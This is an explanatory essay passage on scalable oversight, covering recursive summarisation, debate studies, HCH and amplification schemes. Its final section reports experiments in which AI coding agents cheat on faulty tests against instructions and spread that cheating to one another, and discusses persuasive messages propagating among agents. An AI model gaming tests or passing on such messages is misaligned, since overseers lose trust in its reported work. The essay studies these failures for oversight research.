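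A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one piece of the divided task took. Reading and summarising one passage took about 6.5 minutes, so people would have needed almost 22 hours to write all 200 summaries. Dividing the job saved work only because the model did most of the pieces and people wrote or compared only some of them.

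To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model hadn't seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Some of the human summaries received the same ratings. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and labellers complained that the model confused characters and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention that he became president.

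Some of the mistakes came from judging passages in isolation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model, even with summaries of earlier passages, wrote that he had proposed marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which many small details build up a sense of love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme may be missing from the top-level summary.

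Labellers at the higher levels compared a summary with the summaries below it rather than with the book. If a lower summary wrongly described a dance as a proposal, a higher one that repeated the mistake would look accurate. The finished summaries scored lower than the work at any single level, as one would expect if errors accumulated. Labellers also agreed less with one another when the summaries they were given were less coherent, so poor summaries at lower levels made the feedback at higher levels less reliable.

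In an online discussion, *Summarizing Books with Human Feedback (recursive GPT-3)*, a member of the project described it as a first experiment in supervising long tasks this way. The member expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books, and thought the team should probably have tried more complicated ways of splitting the job. For instance, a model that encounters an unfamiliar character in the second chapter could query one that has read the first. That would be closer to what Ought had in mind, since a worker could ask for missing context.

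### Reading both sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to divide the work, called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which has won. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to expose a lie. In the strict version, the debaters narrow their dispute to one part of the argument, and the person has to judge only that part. Most experiments with people have used a looser version, in which the judge reads all the arguments.

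In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 194 Mechanical Turk workers answer questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. The workers had 90 seconds to look at each passage. Fourteen writers hired through Upwork had prepared an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with supporting quotations, and earned a bonus when a worker chose their answer. To discourage guessing, the workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

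Workers did worst with the passage alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments gave no further improvement. Workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable, since half the arguments were for a wrong answer.

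One round may not be enough, because neither writer gets to answer the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added counter-arguments. It also used better judges, the 16 most accurate of 32 people hired on Upwork, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. After both rounds, judges were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the passage and quotations. Otherwise they answered wrongly or abstained. With a stronger reward for caution, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

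Later studies had better results, but they made a different comparison, between debate and a single adviser who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters and judges were 19 employees of New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debating team and six of the researchers. Judges couldn't see the story, only the arguments and the quotations that debaters chose to reveal, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop.

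In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and also hid the story from the judges. They trained 30 annotators and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and gave the best explanations. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people from Prolific judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people without expert knowledge for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

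| Study | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate beat the single adviser by about ten percentage points in all four studies. But a debate always includes someone defending the right answer, while the adviser defended it only half the time. Michael and colleagues describe their adviser as a worst case, since an ordinary model may be right far more often. In the COVID-19 study, of the people who were right at first and then heard an adviser argue for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

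The largest gains over unaided judgement came in the two studies that hid a story from the judges, so any genuine quotation gave them information they couldn't otherwise have had. The Mechanical Turk workers could already open the passage, and they did best with quotations and no arguments. These results are consistent with evidence being more useful than advocacy. They also suggest caution about harder subjects, where a judge may see all the evidence and still not understand it. Carro and colleagues didn't hide a text, and although debate clearly improved their judges' answers, those answers were only modestly better than chance.

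Even the trained New York judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. In 25%, they stopped after a single round, before anyone could rebut what they had just read. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, so more skilled debaters might help. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a single adviser.

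Combining several human judges also helped. In the 2026 experiments, a weighted vote raised groups' accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining language-model judges made a significant difference, even with larger panels.

### Crowds and models since 2025

*MoNaCo* (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers do some of the splitting themselves. It paid 24 workers 90 cents for each difficult question they wrote, and had workers break the questions into steps using fixed templates. Crowd workers then answered the steps that required looking something up, and the answers to one step filled the gaps in the next. For a question about which of a country's prime ministers were born abroad, for example, workers would first list the prime ministers and then look up where each was born. Of 1,851 questions, 1,315 got a complete set of checked answers. This is good evidence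 that a hired crowd can produce long chains of factual answers, at least with templates for the steps and somebody checking the work. The workers chose the questions, though, so it is weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to split.

Researchers now mostly use language models as the short-lived workers. In one set-up from *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), a model acts as a manager and divides a problem among other models. The workers see neither the original problem nor one another's parts, and they can split their own part again. This is very close to Ought's H, and a worker depends just as much on whoever wrote its instructions. The million-move puzzle showed that models can work this way when each piece contains all the relevant information, but a film review or a novel is harder to divide into such pieces.

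Models have also replaced people as judges, with less consistent results. Khan and colleagues found that model judges reached 76% accuracy after debates, compared with 88% for human judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, which left less room for improvement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability, the weaker side supervised the stronger one successfully most often in debate, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

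In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that disagreed about an expert-level question looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then made the final decision. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate in which neither model could concede.

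Part of the gain comes from giving the weak judge less to do. Once the two models agree, the judge will nearly always accept their answer, so accuracy depends mainly on whether that answer is right. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. If both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge sees no disagreement that could signal the error.

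## Whether well-meaning workers would make the whole system safe

Even if every worker were a real person who thought hard about each question and sincerely wanted to help, a requester would still need to know whether a huge number of them, each working on a small piece of a problem, would together do what she wanted. Alignment researchers have mostly approached this question by arguing about HCH, since nobody can build it and test it.

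### Hugh and his copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit.

If somebody asks Hugh whether a city should build a tram line, he might ask the machine what trams have cost elsewhere and how many people would ride this one. The copy of Hugh who gets the question about passengers might ask further copies about the city's population and buses. Each copy thinks only briefly, but together they can do an enormous amount of thinking.

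Christiano said HCH was the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems. He also defined a version that engineers could build, called HCH<sup>P</sup>, where P is an algorithm that predicts what people will say. HCH<sup>P</sup> is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH<sup>P</sup>. It can't be more capable than P, and Christiano didn't know whether it would be as capable. He also thought that the more guarded Hugh is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect Hugh's interests.

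A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that many machines, some of them strange, might fit the definition. For example, if Hugh passed hard questions on unchanged and repeated whatever came back, a machine that answered "yes" to all of them would fit, and so would one that always answered "no". A tree with a bottom level avoids this problem because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help, and their answers determine the rest.

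Everyone in HCH is a copy of the same person, whereas Mechanical Turk workers were strangers with their own reasons for taking the work. Much of the disagreement about HCH depends on how much this difference matters.

### Three pictures of the person inside

In 2019 William Saunders described three ways to picture the person inside HCH. For each, he asked what would make the system corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and to leave control with the people in charge.

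In the Mechanical Turk picture, a worker called Bob receives a question in ordinary language. He thinks about it briefly, sends sub-questions to other workers and turns their replies into an answer. He sees nothing else of the job. The case for safety is that Bob means well and reasons as people do, so the answer should reflect human values and contain few unpleasant surprises. The workers also write to one another in plain language, which somebody could monitor.

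In the lookup table picture, a table replaces Bob, the hired worker, as the "human" in HCH. A safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning, along with the sub-questions to ask for each one and simple code to combine the replies. Confidence in the system has to come from the team's knowledge of AI safety, proofs about how the system behaves, and demonstrations that it works.

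In the manual picture, Alice's team writes instructions for splitting up questions in a corrigible way, and Bob follows them. The team has tried the manual on many people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do, and it checks his work. Saunders compares Bob to a translator. Nobody could write down the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. Similarly, the team needs Bob because a table covering every question would be too large to write.

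Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk picture may be safer than a system with no people in it, but he calls it incomplete. As the system grew, he would find it hard to trust the workers not to hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. For instance, Bob might mean well but recommend running a program that another worker had praised, without knowing that it was dangerous. Alice's team has at least had the chance to think about such cases beforehand.

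A commenter objected that the table and the manual remove one reason people had been optimistic about Christiano's approach, namely that a system that learned to reason as people do might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob only follows a manual, safety again depends on researchers noticing and solving every important problem in advance.

Saunders agreed to some extent. Bob could still notice a typo and answer the intended question, while a table would fail unless the team had added misspelled versions of the questions. The team could also add a thousand questions that check for signs of trouble, but it would need some way to correct every kind of mistake the system might make. Saunders still thought human-like parts were not enough without "a larger story about how the whole computation is going to be safe".

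Some projects have already moved from the Mechanical Turk picture towards the manual. OpenAI's second summarising project, for example, gave labellers practice comparisons and held regular calls with them. But its researchers were teaching people to judge summaries, which is much easier than teaching them to keep a powerful system under control.

### Combining unreliable people

Even well-meaning people have bad days, and small risks add up over a long job. Christiano's reliability amplification is a way to make each decision safer.

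Three agents, who could be people or machines, discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random from those with the most votes. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of trying to sabotage the decision. Two or more saboteurs will turn up together only about 0.03% of the time. A lone saboteur will turn up 2.9% of the time, and the result then depends on whether the other two recognise a bad proposal:

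| How often the group picks a lone saboteur's proposal | Overall chance of a bad action |
|---|---|
| One time in three (no better than chance) | 1.0% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% |
| Never | 0.03% |

These figures assume that two saboteurs always get their way. If the honest agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, three agents are no more reliable than one.

Christiano lists several ways this is harder than taking a majority vote on a question with one right answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, the error rate stays at 1%. Plans with several steps are harder still, because three agents may each have a different good plan, and taking one agent's first step commits the group to that agent's plan. If that agent fails later, the others may not know how to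 continue, so they would have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out.

The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence would probably get its way in a discussion with two friendly humans. The more time agents spend criticising proposals, the less they have for thinking of good ones, so the group becomes more reliable but somewhat less capable.

Christiano's full scheme alternates this procedure with delegation, which makes the system more capable but less reliable. Suppose one round of delegation raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one round of discussion lowers ability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. It takes log R′ / log R rounds of discussion to undo the damage from one round of delegation. The system therefore gains ability without becoming less reliable only if

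Δ′ > Δ · log R′ / log R

If delegation makes failure ten times as likely and discussion makes it a third as likely, each round of delegation needs about 2.1 rounds of discussion to offset the added risk of failure. For the system to gain ability overall, a round of delegation must then add more than 2.1 times as much ability as a round of discussion takes away. Christiano thought a condition of this kind was plausible but far from certain.

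### Questions that mislead every copy

The failures discussed so far happen by chance. Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* also considers failures that a particular message causes. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If ten copies of him worked as a group, the others could outvote the one who felt it. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade all ten copies who read it, because they share all their blind spots.

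Christiano calls such a message an attack. He proposes to defend against attacks by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain one. He thought people could test this by searching for attacks. Someone who writes a possible attack every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a year of 40-hour weeks, so ten people produce about two million. He guessed that people aiming for promising messages would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing messages at random. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random messages. He felt fairly safe relying on there being no attack among 10<sup>8</sup> random messages, but unsafe relying on there being none among 10<sup>30</sup>.

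Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) shows how little a person could read under such a limit. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>8</sup> possible two-word phrases, and 10<sup>30</sup> corresponds to phrases of a little over seven words. If this defence limits a person to a set of 10<sup>8</sup> messages, the team could ask for a response to each one, store the responses in a lookup table and use the table instead of the person. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a system could do a task by consulting such a table, however many times, should also doubt that it could do the task with a person whose inputs are this restricted.

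People also lose skills when they see so little. Translators who never see a whole sentence translate worse, and Christiano accepts that the system might end up able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. He thinks it could still recognise a cat in a picture by breaking the claim that it shows a cat into smaller claims about the shape of the ears, and finally about single pixels. But Saunders points out that people don't look at pictures that way. The original hope was that the machine would learn from people how to reason, but here people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason. Christiano later wrote that this way of splitting questions could not make the system secure by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

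A group can also go wrong without any attack. In an example from *Universality and Security Amplification*, someone asks a colleague for a description of the user's values, then asks another colleague what behaviour would be best according to those values. Both questions sound sensible and both colleagues may answer honestly, but the second treats an approximate description as complete. If the user is described as wanting to meet every deadline, the plan that best fits the description may stop the user from postponing anything, which takes control away from the user even though nobody meant to.

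Christiano says avoiding this requires more than "being sensible". The person has to understand which kinds of planning make a system hard to correct, and he expected this understanding to require new theoretical work. This supports Saunders's case for a manual, but it also means Alice's team doesn't yet know everything the manual should include.

### Honest people in a large organisation

Christiano also mentioned the danger that some messages may spread through a group because they are good at spreading. The alignment researcher John Wentworth emphasised this danger more in a 2022 attack on HCH that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and rejects its defenders' claim that its members, unlike real bureaucrats, would only be trying to help. Wentworth argues that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that their organisations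 work badly anyway because it is hard to coordinate people and to explain one person's work to another.

He then describes how honest people could spread a bad message. Someone far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is compelling, the next person passes the message up, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, many such messages will start and people on the way up will choose among them, so the message that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of a vast number.

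A simple calculation shows when this would become a problem. Suppose everyone consults ten people, so there are a million people six levels below the top, and one in 100,000 of them writes such a message. That makes ten messages, and five people have to pass each one on before it reaches the top. If half the readers pass them on, each message has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the top, so 0.3 messages arrive on average. With one more level, there are 100 messages with a 1 in 64 chance each, and the average rises to 1.6.

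If only one reader in 20 passes arguments on, each extra level makes it less likely that any will arrive. The threshold is one reader in ten, because each person consults ten others. This calculation assumes that readers decide independently, but copies of Hugh would not, because an argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the next.

The cryptographer Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth was too confident. Dai said that economists' theories of why markets are inefficient and why large firms exist all depend on people having different interests. If everyone in the models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies would vanish, and it would be unclear why people work in large firms instead of selling their services to one another as independent contractors. The members of HCH would share the same interests and supply unlimited free labour, and Dai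 asked why that wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is about information. People can learn from a price how much others value something, which is useful even if they all want the same outcome. Another commenter gave the example of a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about what they could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This greatly reduced the negotiating, even though the housemates had already trusted one another to be honest.

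Dai didn't dispute that prices are useful among honest people. He said conflicting interests add another problem, because people misstate what something is worth to them to get a better deal, and some deals that would benefit both sides never happen. Gathering information may also take a lot of work, but HCH would have all the labour it needed.

Wentworth had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and he said they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He expected even well-meaning people to play down evidence against their own answers out of habit, and copies of them would have the same habit.

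Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful than Wentworth. He argued that copies would have less office politics, and that a good procedure designed for one copy could be used by all the others, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted the point about training but said that researchers should then make training central to their proposals and test it with people. Wentworth thought a small team of his own copies would do much better than he could alone. He also suspected that most people would expect an organisation of their own copies to outperform existing organisations, and that most of them would be wrong.

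The relay experiment supports Wentworth on coordination, since its players were volunteers with nothing to gain from failure and still spent much of their time catching up. But Shah had predicted before anyone played that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone, and he would have been more optimistic with 30-minute turns. The experiment therefore does little to settle whether practised copies with a good procedure would do better.

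### What strangers can show about copies

Mechanical Turk workers had the conflicting interests that Dai considers important. A worker who clicked at random or pasted in a chatbot's answer saved time at the requester's expense. HCH excludes such conflicts by assumption, as Ought did when it set aside the principal–agent problem. Careless clicking and traded accounts are therefore weak evidence against HCH.

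Mistakes by people who were trying to do the job well are better evidence of whether good intentions would make the system safe. Two Soylent workers each made a reasonable edit to the same sentence, and its two halves no longer matched. Ought's judges accepted false claims because they couldn't see what was missing. None of these people gained by getting it wrong, so more goodwill would not have helped.

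Replacing strangers with copies of Hugh removes the conflict of interest, but it also removes the variety that makes voting useful. Five copies who get the same question will tend to make the same mistake.

Models that imitate workers might not avoid the conflict either. One participant in an online discussion of factored cognition noted that developers would need too much data to copy one person, so they would have to blend many people's work. If they paid for that work by the task and people hurried through it, the model would learn to give hurried answers, even though it would earn nothing by rushing.

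Others think the person inside the system doesn't need good values at all. Vaniver, a contributor to the same discussion, describes the hope that each unit is "cheap" and "honest". An honest unit, in this sense, devotes all its effort to the question it receives and sends its messages in plain English where the operator can read them. If everyone in a bureaucracy just did their job, an overseer could follow the paperwork to find out what was going on, and nobody would set up a shadow bureaucracy unless asked to.

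This requires less of workers than wisdom or kindness. Another contributor thought that was fortunate, because most people with great power over the world would probably destroy themselves by accident, and perhaps everyone else too. Mechanical Turk workers were cheap, and most reported their die rolls fairly honestly, but Vaniver's standard is stricter than not lying. People in organisations learn to tell the boss what he wants to hear, and workers had a similar reason to write whatever they thought a requester would approve. Honest units would not prevent the problem in Christiano's example either, where two honest answers led to a plan that took control away from the user.

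### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents now work in large groups, so researchers can test directly how behaviour spreads among many copies of one system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent could act honestly by writing a correct program and failing that test, or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade. Most of the 17 experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model.

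Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team members who didn't read it cheated in four of 68. Like a worker who thinks about her approval rate, many agents did what would get their work accepted, even though they had read a rule against cheating.

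Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. This may be because every correct program failed the faulty test, and agents could learn how to pass it even from a rejected cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the programs of six neighbours without any labels. In each network, one agent was assigned to cheat in every round and 64 were assigned to be honest. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In smaller teams, though, a warning was much less effective once the cheat was recorded as accepted. In that case,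 82% of agents still cheated after the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

These agents were copies of one model and had no wages to compete for, so shared interests are not enough to keep a group honest. The results are weaker evidence about HCH, for three reasons. The model sometimes cheated when working alone, so it was less well-meaning than Hugh. The agents copied working programs from one another, while people in HCH pass answers up to whoever asked. Every task also had the same kind of flaw.

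The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For this temptation, at least, using more trustworthy parts protected the group.

Forgetting also reduced cheating. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Ought's H, who leaves after one task and remembers nothing, would have some of this protection.

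Two other studies come closer to Wentworth's worry about persuasive messages. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating can become more common along a chain of AI agents as the justifications for it become more persuasive. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested ideas they had designed to spread from agent to agent. Their condition for spread matches the one for the tree. If p is the chance that an agent passes an idea on to another it meets, the idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others.

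Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, though some still spread. Many also changed along the way, as when a call for AI rights became a vague promise among agents to treat one another as real. A changed idea may no longer serve whoever started it, but it can spread just as well.

A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune to this kind of message, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". The warning served the purpose that Saunders gave to Alice's manual, but somebody had to know about such messages before they could warn agents against them.
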